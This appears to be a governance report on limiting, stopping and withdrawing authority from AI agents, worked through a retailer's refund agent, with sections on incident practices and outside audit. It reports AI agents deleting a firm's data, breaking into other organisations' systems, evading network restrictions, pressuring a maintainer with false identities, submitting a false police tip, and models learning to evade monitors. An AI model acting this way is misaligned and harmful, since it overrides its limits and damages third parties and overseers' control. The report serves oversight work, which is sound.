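Reversing a refund means charging the customer's card, and an agent with that power could also charge customers by mistake. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore treats any compensating action, such as this charge, as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. Staff at the retailer should keep that authority. The retailer can also write down how to reverse each kind of action before it allows the agent to take it, which addresses a criticism in *POLAR* (2026) that people can audit existing systems' rollbacks only after they have run.

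### Undoing an action and repairing its harm

PocketOS got its data back after a few days, but the loss had already disrupted its customers' businesses, and the recovery came too late for any traveller left without a car. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports the founder's account that reservations and new sign-ups disappeared, and that some rental firms couldn't find records for people who had arrived to collect cars.

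Whether people can undo an action also depends on the system around it. Tomašev and colleagues list deleting a database and sending an external email among irreversible tasks, and want stricter barriers to liability around such tasks. Backups or delays can make a deletion reversible, but a backup can't undo an email that the recipient has read. The retailer should classify each action by whether it has reversed that action in a test.

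The exposure calculation should include the cost of correcting errors. If correcting each wrong refund also costs $15 in staff time and a $25 voucher, the largest loss per action is $240, and a day's exposure rises from $66,700 to $80,000.

### Automatic circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops an agent when a measurement crosses a threshold. IT-Online reports that Gartner recommends one, together with rapid rollback, for agents that act autonomously. The retailer might stop the agent whenever it pays too many refunds in an hour. If refunds averaged 14 an hour and varied purely at random, a threshold of 25 would stop the agent about three times a month when nothing was wrong, and a threshold of 30 about once a year. Real demand rises and falls during the day, so the retailer should set different thresholds for busy and quiet hours.

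Volume is a poor signal for some faults. Digital Today reports that an IBM executive described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Such an agent could process a normal number of refunds and still get many of them wrong. The retailer's breaker should also monitor for repeated payments to the same cards, a sudden rise in the share of requests approved, and payments without a matching trace.

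The breaker belongs in the payment system, where the agent can't switch it off. Once it trips, payments should stay blocked until a person has looked at the cause, because a breaker that resets itself every hour lets the same fault start again each time.

### Manual stops and drills

ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* describes a survey in which 74% of more than 2,500 industry leaders said they had shut down or rolled back a customer service AI agent because of governance failures. Among organisations that reported fully mature safeguards, the figure was 81%, perhaps because they notice more failures. Sinch, a communications company that sells products in this market, commissioned the survey. The figures don't separate emergency stops from planned withdrawals.

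Some suppliers offer a single control for all of a company's agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Bill McDermott, chief executive of ServiceNow, promotes a "kill switch" that can pause, redirect or stop any of them. Experts cited by Digital Today warn that a stop requires halting several workflows at once. For the refund agent, a stop has to block new payments, cancel queued ones and cut off any helpers that still hold authority the agent gave them, none of which happens when someone closes the chat window.

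A drill measures how long that takes. Staff can queue several $1 refunds to a test account, raise an alarm without warning the people on duty, and see which payments still go through. The results might look like this:

| Step | Weekday morning | Sunday night |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the alarm | 5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| That person decides to stop the agent | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
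| The stop reaches the payment system | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The last queued payment halts | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 45 minutes | 9 hours |
| Exposure after the alarm | $2,100 | $25,000 |

Faster software would barely improve the Sunday result. The retailer needs someone on call, an automatic breaker, or a lower limit at night.

The 20 minutes spent deciding are also worth reducing. The grant lets the refund team leader suspend the agent without anyone else's approval, and a deputy should have the same power when the leader is away. Stopping the agent for an hour sends about 14 refunds to approvers, which costs $14 at $1 each, while a faulty agent could lose about $2,800 in that time. If every real fault caused the full loss, stopping would cover its cost even if only one alarm in 200 was genuine. Managers should tell staff to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards,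 and shouldn't punish anyone for a false alarm.

That calculation assumes approvers are available. A full day at Level 2 takes about 11 hours of their time. If a retailer had moved them to other work after adopting Level 3, it would have 333 customers waiting by the next morning. At least one drill a year should include handling a day's refunds without the agent.

Stopping halfway through a task can cause damage. If an agent has told a customer that a refund is complete but the payment is still in the queue, cancelling the payment breaks a promise. An agent stopped while moving records between databases could leave some in both and others in neither. Engineers can reduce this risk by defining safe stopping points. The refund system, for instance, could let the bank finish any payment it has already accepted, cancel the rest, and give staff a list of the customers to contact.

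## Raising, lowering and withdrawing authority

An agent's authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, and Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust. Part of the rise may only reflect users changing the default setting, which required approval for every action at the time of the study.

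The retailer's refund team could drift in the same way. If the team starts approving refunds in batches of 50, the grant still puts the agent at Level 2, even though nobody is checking its work.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were watching it and stepping in when needed. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. These reasons mostly concern getting the work done, so a rising interruption rate is weak evidence that users would catch a harmful action.

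When other companies ran agents on Anthropic's models, people also appeared to be less involved in harder work, taking part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

In Anthropic's sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that was still about 8,000 actions. Counting calls also understates how many tasks end in something irreversible. If the refund agent makes 20 lookups before each payment, fewer than 5% of its calls are payments, even though every task ends in one. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and all came from one company's models, so the figures are a poor guide to refunds.

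### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic argues from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas a rise driven only by better models should have jumped with each release. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

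Turn length is an ambiguous measure, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a better model may finish the same job sooner. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Anthropic contrasts its figures with METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. That horizon measures how long a person would need to do the tasks, not how long the model runs, so the difference between five hours and 45 minutes does not measure the overhang.

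Even a real overhang would not be a reason to extend an agent's authority, because it concerns capability, and a capable agent may still lack limits, reliable audits or a way to reverse its mistakes. The companies making the argument also gain from greater use of agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote a similar view.

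Anthropic advises regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. That suits software, where developers can test the output before releasing it. It suits refunds less well, because intervening after the payment is usually too late. Anthropic accepts that the shift away from approving each action may be slower, or take another form, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

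### Tying authority to current evidence

An organisation can prevent drift by writing down how evidence changes an agent's authority. Shajari sets out such a rule under the name Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization. It begins by selecting the evidence that counts:

E*ₜ = { e ∈ Eₜ : Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ) }

Eₜ is all the evidence available at time t, and Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. A piece of evidence e counts only if it is both valid and applicable. Authority then follows from:

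Aₜ = F(A_max, Xₜ, E*ₜ, Cₜ, P), with Aₜ never exceeding A_max

A_max is the authority ceiling, Cₜ is the set of claims that the evidence supports, P is the organisation's policy, and F is the rule that combines them. At the retailer, the steps might run as follows:

1. **Evidence.** Auditors checked 3,000 refunds in spring and found no serious errors. The audit is valid if it is genuine and up to date. It applies if the agent and the requests still resemble those the auditors saw.
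2. **Claims.** The audit supports the claim that the agent makes fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 ordinary refunds.
3. **Policy.** The finance controller has decided that the agent may pay up to $200 alone while that claim holds, and needs approval for every refund when it does not.
4. **Ceiling.** The agent may never pay more than $250 alone, whatever its record.

In December, many people return gifts that somebody else bought. The spring audit's results still stand, but it contains few such cases, so it isn't good evidence that the agent handles them well. That is enough reason to move gift returns back to Level 2, even without evidence that the agent handles them badly. The agent keeps its authority over ordinary refunds.

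Shajari tested this behaviour on a simulated trading agent with a ceiling of $30,000 per order. In familiar market conditions, the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the market entered conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The agent regained its authority when familiar conditions returned. The model, its instructions and its tools stayed the same throughout.

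Another test applied two policies to identical evidence after the market changed. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. An agent's authority therefore depends on how much risk someone decides is acceptable, as well as on the evidence.

These tests show that the software followed its rules in one simulated setting, but not that the rules produced the right amount of authority. Shajari tested reductions and recoveries but not a gradual rise from a low starting point. The method also depends on people recording which conditions each piece of evidence relies on. If nobody noted that the spring audit included few gifts, the system's authority would stay the same in December. It would also stay the same if the monitoring missed a change.

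### Actions approved before the change

Lowering a limit doesn't affect an action that has already passed the check and is waiting in a queue. Shajari's remedy is a version number, called an authority epoch, which increases whenever the agent's authority changes in either direction. A queued trade illustrates how it works:

1. The system authorises an order under version 41, attaches that number to the order and places it in a queue.
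2. New evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the current version becomes 42. Nobody has edited the policy.
3. A program takes the order from the queue and tries to submit it.
4. The enforcement point compares 41 with 42 and rejects the order. The agent can ask again, but the order must pass every check under version 42.

The retailer could use the same method for refunds held during its four-hour delay. If the controller cuts the limit from $200 to $100, about 56 refunds will be waiting. Software can recheck them all immediately, release the small ones and send the rest to approvers. Shajari's prototype keeps one version number for all of an agent's authority, so even a change to the gift-card rules would force a recheck of every queued refund.

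A team leader can also approve a single refund, say for $240, and then withdraw the approval after noticing a forged receipt. The agent's general limits haven't changed, so the version number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second number for such cases but has not implemented it.

The authority could also change after the enforcement point compares the version numbers but before the bank accepts the payment. The payment system can close this gap for its own records by checking the version and committing the payment in one indivisible step. When an outside bank commits the payment, closing the gap requires the bank's cooperation.

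The queue with versions 41 and 42 is an illustration. In the actual test, which involved no queue or outside company, Shajari presented an order authorised under version 1 to a local gateway after the version had changed to 2. The gateway rejected the order before it reached a simulated broker.

### What should trigger a review

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, identify six overlapping classes of change that can make a grant of authority out of date: changes in the agent's control software, its tools, the agents it delegates to, the stage of the task, the sources that influence it, and the mechanisms that enforce its limits. The table applies these classes to the refund agent and adds changed conditions, incidents and expiry dates.

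| Trigger | Example | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | The supplier releases a new version | Return to Level 2 until the new version has its own evidence |
| New tool | The agent gains access to gift-card balances | Keep existing authority and require approval for anything involving the new tool |
| New data source or memory | The agent starts saving notes from customers' messages | Keep the notes out of payment decisions until someone reviews them |
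| New sub-agent | Another supplier's agent examines the photographs | Let it read one photograph at a time and do nothing else |
| New stage of the task | The agent moves from preparing a refund to paying it | Check the payment against the limits before any money moves |
| Changed conditions | Gift returns rise after Christmas | Require approval for gift returns |
| Weakened control | Engineers switch off logging for maintenance | Stop unapproved payments until logging resumes |
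| Incident | A refund reaches a stranger | Require approval for similar refunds during the investigation |
| Expiry date | The grant ends on 30 April 2027 | Return to Level 2 automatically |

Saved notes deserve particular attention because they can turn one customer's message into a lasting instruction. A fraudster might write that customers of a certain reseller never need to send photographs. Any damage is limited to that conversation unless the agent saves the claim as a rule, which would put every later refund for that reseller at risk even though the model and tools have not changed.

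A change in the stage of a task is even easier to miss. When a coding agent moves from testing a program on a developer's machine to publishing it for customers, its model, prompt and tools may stay the same while the consequences of its actions change. Monitoring the agent's software would not reveal this change, so the limits on its authority have to depend on the stage of the work.

Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant should list in advance the kinds of change under which it remains valid, which they call a transition envelope. Any other change suspends the grant before the next consequential action. Cancelling the grant whenever any file changes would be impractical, because correcting a spelling mistake in the refund agent's prompt would stop the agent. Checking only the list of tools would miss a new model.

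The refund agent's grant already returns the agent to Level 2 when the model, tools or refund policy change. Changes to prompts, data sources, saved notes or payment controls should have the same effect. The grant could exempt small corrections to the wording of the refund policy, provided that someone outside the refund team decides what counts as small.

### Lowering authority quickly and raising it slowly

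Software can lower the agent's level on suspicion alone, because an unnecessary day at Level 2 costs the retailer far less than a day at Level 3 with a serious fault. It can do this using the automatic stops that already monitor the payment system.

Raising the level of authority should take longer than lowering it and require a person's decision. Good evidence accumulates slowly, and anyone who could produce the right numbers could exploit a rule that raised authority automatically. Shajari recommends increasing authority in one respect at a time. A trading agent might be allowed to place small orders in widely traded shares but still not to borrow, trade derivatives or move money. Similarly, 3,000 good refunds are no evidence that the refund agent can safely change customers' bank details.

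Fast reductions and slow increases are expensive when the alarms are false. Suppose that staff audit 5% of refunds, about 117 a week, and that any serious error returns the agent to Level 2 for six weeks of new audits. An agent that makes 1 serious error in 1,000 refunds, which is the retailer's target, would still have an 11% chance of losing its level each week:

1 − 0.999¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.11

The system would stay at Level 3 for about nine weeks on average, then spend six weeks at Level 2. Even if it requalified every time, it would spend 40% of the year at Level 2, at a cost of about $48,000 in approvals.

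A less sensitive rule avoids most of this problem. If the agent loses its level only after two serious errors in one weekly sample, the same good agent would lose it by chance about once every three years. An agent whose error rate had jumped to 5% would still have a 98% chance of losing its level in the first week. But the rule reacts slowly to smaller declines, so staff should also track total errors over several months. They should investigate single errors too, since one refund to a stranger may reveal a fault that will recur.

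The retailer can save more time by separating restoration from promotion. If a broken counter caused the alarm, the audits behind Level 3 still apply, so the agent can return to that level the same day. Putting it through promotion again would add six weeks of approvals without improving safety. If a new model caused the alarm, the old audits don't apply to it, and the retailer needs new evidence.

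An agent whose results are near a threshold may repeatedly lose and regain authority. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means requiring better results to regain a level than to keep it. For example, the agent might lose Level 3 when its estimated error rate exceeds 0.5% and regain it only when the rate falls below 0.2%.

Slow restoration also gives people a reason to hide problems. If reporting one bad refund means six weeks of extra work for the customer service department, its staff may decide it was only a misunderstanding. The finance controller's staff should therefore classify the errors. A competitor or prankster could also send false complaints to force the agent back to Level 2, so complaints should start an investigation and lower the level only when other records support them.

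### A ceiling that a good record cannot raise

Many organisations plan to give agents more freedom as they prove themselves. Zhang and Zhang accept this up to a fixed boundary. Their rule for an agent's authority at time t is:

Pₜ = Pₜ^prop ∩ B

B is the ceiling, the set of effects that the user permitted when issuing the grant. Pₜ^prop is the authority that the system proposes on current evidence, and ∩ keeps only what lies in both sets. If the evidence suggests that the refund agent could handle $400 refunds and the ceiling is $250, the agent may pay up to $250. Within the ceiling, lowering authority requires no evidence, and raising it requires whatever evidence the grant specifies. Changing the ceiling requires a new grant.

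Zhang and Zhang distrust performance records as a security boundary because the agent helps produce them. Successful tasks, passed tests and low error rates may all come from the same session in which the agent would gain authority. Suppose the retailer counts complaints as errors. An agent that pays everyone who complains would have an excellent record while losing the retailer a lot of money. Random audits by the finance controller's staff are better evidence because the agent can't choose the cases or grade them. But even these audits only measure how often the agent errs in ordinary work, and a determined fraudster may still find a message that fools it.

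The ceiling and the transition envelope protect against different problems. If the retailer changes its model supplier, the agent's grant may be suspended even if it requests only a $5 refund, well within the ceiling, because the controller approved a different system. Shajari's method instead recalculates after the change, which might leave the agent with enough authority for small refunds. Recalculation interrupts less work, but it relies more on someone having correctly recorded what the evidence depends on.

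Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can carry its effects beyond the ceiling if four conditions hold. Every consequential action must pass through the monitor, the monitor must correctly identify what each action will do, any authority the agent passes on must stay within the ceiling, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. An old administrative interface that accepts payments directly would break the first condition. The proof doesn't cover whether permitted actions are wise, so an agent could repeatedly pay $200 to fraudsters without exceeding the ceiling.

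No one has measured how often grants become outdated in practice or how many harmless changes the method would interrupt. Setting the ceiling also remains a matter of judgement. A $10,000 ceiling would barely protect the retailer, while a $50 ceiling would send most refunds to staff. The strongest argument for fixing the ceiling in advance is that the controller chooses it before the agent has had a run of good months and managers have come to depend on the savings.

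### Withdrawing authority from work already under way

Ending an agent's authority is harder when it has passed work to others. Suppose the refund agent shares an image-checking agent with the retailer's warranty agent. A refund is in the payment queue when the controller withdraws the refund agent's authority. Staff successfully cancel its task, end its process and revoke its credential, but the queued refund can still go through.

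Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop are incomplete.

| Sign | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The system acknowledges the cancellation | It has received the request or tried to act on it | Queued work finishes |
| The agent's process ends | One program has stopped | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs continue |
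| The agent's credential stops working | The issuer rejects that credential | Credentials derived from it still work, and other systems complete requests they have already accepted |
| One system reports an empty queue | That system has no work left | A message from another system arrives a moment later |

Shutting down everything the refund agent ever used would stop the payment, but it would also stop the image-checking agent's work on warranty claims. Zhu and Wang's method separates the two by recording which original grant, or "root", each piece of work depends on. Withdrawal then has five steps:

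1. A central record retires the current version of the refund grant, so that no system can issue new authority under it.
2. Every system that could produce a consequence, such as the payment and email systems, installs a "fence" that rejects anything depending on the retired version.
3. Each system accounts for its remaining work. It closes each item, records that the item took effect before the fence, or moves it to another grant that independently permits it.
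4. A coordinator matches the messages that systems sent each other with the messages they received. This finds work that was between two queues when each one looked empty.
5. An independent verifier checks the collected evidence and reports that the withdrawal is complete, incomplete or impossible to determine. A lack of response never counts as success.

The image-checking agent loses access to refund photographs but can continue working on warranty claims, because the warranty grant permits that work. Moving work to another grant requires an explicit record, since otherwise the refund agent's old authority could continue under the warranty agent's name.

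A refund may still reach the payment system after the first step but before that system's fence is installed. The method records such payments but does not reverse them, so the time taken to install fences adds to the retailer's exposure. Fences are therefore more urgent on the payment system than on systems that only read data.

Zhu and Wang built a set of tests in which a scheduled action tries to take effect after the shutdown. The action took effect in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that retired the grant without installing fences. It was blocked in two runs that retired the grant and installed fences, in a run where a system restarted, and in another where an old process tried to continue. All 17 tests produced the expected outcome, but they used no outside providers, so they demonstrate the method's logic but not its performance across real companies' systems.

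The main practical obstacle is that the retailer needs other companies to cooperate. If an outside company can't confirm what it has accepted, install a fence or guarantee that old requests expire, the retailer can't establish that the withdrawal is complete. The retailer should therefore ask its payment provider about cancellation and confirmation before moving the agent to Level 3. If the provider offers neither, the retailer can hold payments in its own queue and release them as late as possible.

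### Withdrawals at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had to withdraw authority from their own systems in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A rule that automatically lowers authority would not have helped before 20 July, because it acts only on detected problems.

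OpenAI then withdrew permission for whole categories of work. Its September account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model where it did not meet strengthened controls. METR independently investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings two days before the large run restarted. Investigating what went wrong can guide new safeguards, but it does not test whether they work.

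Problems recurred within a month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents over the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition is better than a fixed date because it depends on the controls, but OpenAI, which wants to resume, decides whether it has met the condition. A stronger condition would name the tests in advance and have someone outside the company run them.

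OpenAI also withheld authority from a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, by shelving its planned October release. Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A model may attack a target in an evaluation only if the target is part of the test. A misconfiguration can remove that condition without any change to the model, its instructions or its task. Zhang and Zhang want this kind of change in enforcement to suspend a grant of authority. Before restarting such an evaluation, a laboratory needs evidence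 that the boundary now holds, rather than more evidence of the model's skill. For example, it could check that the network blocks an attempt to reach an outside system.

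## Incident reporting, outside audit, insurance and law

The retailer can write a grant, enforce it, audit refunds and stop the agent without outside help. But it can't learn from its own records about a failure that has so far happened only at other firms. Its finance controller may be independent of customer service, but works for the company whose claims need checking. And if the agent seriously harms a customer, the retailer may not have the money to compensate them.

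### Learning from failures elsewhere

A single retailer would need to go about six years without a $30,000 loss to claim that such losses happen less than once every two years. A group of 72 similar retailers accumulates six years of experience every month. If each suffered one such loss every two years, the group would have about three a month, and every member could study how they happened. Pooling their records is less informative if the retailers' agents share a model and therefore its flaws. To calculate a failure rate, the group also needs to know how many refunds each agent handled.

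Few such figures exist for AI agents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarises some that the UK's AI Security Institute published in August 2026. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions against real projects and people. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result does not measure how often ordinary products fail.

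The refused code is an example of a near miss. Near misses are usually more common than harmful incidents, and firms have less to lose by admitting them. Eurasia Review's opinion article argues for a common record that organisations in different countries could compare. The retailer might fill one in as follows:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Decide a $380 refund request |
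| Boundary crossed | After the payment system asked for approval, the agent tried to pay through an old administrative interface |
| Evidence | Trace of the attempt and the interface's own log |
| Containment | The interface refused the agent's credential |
| Effects | None; an approver decided the refund |

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange meant for learning and prevention, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. The difference affects what firms will disclose, because a retailer that expects a fine will report little beyond what the law requires. Near misses therefore fit better in an exchange that carries no penalty.

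### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, the US bodies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit but must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

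"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The refund agent shows how much depends on that word.

| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The agent pays $380 through the old interface to avoid asking for approval | Control incident, if significant |
| The agent tries this and the interface refuses | Near miss |
| A fraudster's message tricks the agent into refunding somebody else's order | Not primarily a control incident, because an attacker directed it |
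| The agent mistakes an intact kettle for a broken one and refunds $60 | Ordinary error |

The agencies have a good reason for leaving out the fraudster, because an agent that breaks its limits unprompted needs a different investigation from one that obeyed a hostile message. But fraud is one of the retailer's main worries, so its own incident log should cover all four events and record the cause of each.

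The ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often; run drills; partner with external auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Secure monitors | Place decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep rejected tool calls as well as completed ones; pause similar agents |
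| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Test the controls before restarting |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify organisations whose systems the agent passed through, even if they weren't its target |

In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to restrain a model. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier that month that frontier companies do almost exactly this, because their tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want people to verify the key facts of an incident, and want models from outside the suspect model's family to cross-check those facts, because a model from the same family might share the fault under investigation.

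The conditions for resuming work are the most useful part for an organisation deciding whether to restore authority. National Law Review lists what the agencies ask an operator to do:

1. Rebuild the system from verified copies of the model, software and tool settings.
2. Fix or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited.
3. Check that monitoring, logging, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
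4. Verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the organisation accepts, and write an after-action report.

After the attempted $380 payment, the retailer would close the old interface, repeat the attempt in a sandbox and confirm that the payment system raises an alarm. Passing this test shows only that the new control catches a repeat of that incident, so testers should also try variations, such as a different interface.

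For incidents during training, the agencies add that recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, a developer that penalises a model only for misbehaviour that a monitor detects could train the model to evade the monitor.

These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's stated test for ending its September pause, which was confidence in additional safeguards. But they leave the same people in charge. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, training runs, evaluations and deployments should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Auditors are to assess the controls, but they have no veto in either article's account.

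### What the practices offer deployers and victims

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they say the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents". Their definition of a control incident includes actions during an agent's ordinary use, and one of their examples is an unauthorised financial transaction. But an agent that handles short refund cases within a $200 limit differs quite a bit from the systems they had in mind.

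ExecutiveGov reports that members of Task Group 8, part of a NIST consortium, gave feedback on the document. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Their feedback may partly explain the document's emphasis.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in victims' defences. The criticism is partly right. The agencies ask developers to accept reports from outsiders, notify those affected, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams, but all of this depends on the developer noticing the incident and choosing to follow voluntary advice. If someone else's agent enters a company's systems, the company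 still has to detect the intrusion itself, and it may be unable to tell whether the intruder is an agent or a human.

NIST plans guidance that would suit deployers better. MeriTalk reports that the agency intends to update its main incident-response publication, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other harmful actions. The second part could cover a refund agent that pays the wrong people without a security breach.

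### How long outsiders wait to be told

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia's police while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a form claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out.

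| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make it public | 83 |

The police gave these dates for the tip, discovery and notification, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. They got the date of discovery from Anthropic. A spam filter had caught the tip, so it never reached investigators, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

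The police heard about the tip after 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. A law requiring notification within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by at most six days. Better monitoring would have helped far more. Reporting deadlines matter more when a company knows about an incident and stays silent.

Parnes cites similar total delays in two other cases: 84 days for a breach of Australia's Medicare portal, and about four months before Google confirmed a breach from May. These totals don't show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure, which need different remedies. The known cases may also be a small share of all cases. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

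Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. In another case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal in all the cases the company had identified. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a control that works even when nobody has thought to forbid a particular action.

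The retailer can detect incidents sooner by making its agent easy to recognise. Every message from the refund agent should say that it is automated and give a contact address that a person monitors. The Philadelphia tip appeared to come from a member of the public, so even a suspicious officer would not have known whom to call.

### Four kinds of outside check

An outside check can test what the company says about its controls, although each kind examines something different.

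| Kind | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit | Records and controls at a chosen time | Misses changes between visits |
| Embedded evaluator | Decisions as people make them | May grow close to colleagues or depend on the company for access |
| Certification | Whether a firm or product meets a standard | May say little about one agent's error rate |
| Register of auditors | Who may audit, and complaints about them | Doesn't check any agent directly |

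Embedded evaluators work inside a company with continuing access to its systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Continuing access suits a laboratory whose models and training runs change every week. Evaluators who can see a test in progress may notice a misconfigured network before an agent gets through it, whereas an annual auditor would learn of the problem afterwards. Embedded evaluators are useful to the public only if they are allowed to publish findings that the company dislikes.

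Certification is easier to use in contracts because a buyer can ask for a certificate. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, indicates that a firm has procedures for governing its AI systems. It doesn't show, for example, that an AI agent handling refunds makes fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 cases.

An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, and an equally strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier. The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, proposed a public register on which AI auditors would have to enrol and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register helps the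 state exclude dishonest auditors, but enrolment alone isn't evidence of competence.

The retailer can't afford an embedded evaluator for one refund agent, so an annual audit is more realistic. The outside auditor should do more than recheck a few refunds, because under the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 cases supports only a claim that fewer than 1% are wrong. The auditor would learn more by testing the retailer's own checks, by attempting forbidden payments and planting 50 bad refunds among those that the finance controller's staff will audit.

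### Auditors and the firms that pay them

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the following year. To keep the contract without lying, the auditor can accept a narrow scope, describe a failed control as an "opportunity for improvement", or let the company edit the summary.

In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists measured this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to check their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported many emissions as just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The new system made auditors about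 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an AI company's controls. But every part of the treatment has a counterpart for AI agents. An industry body could collect fees and assign auditors, and a second auditor could repeat a random share of the tests.

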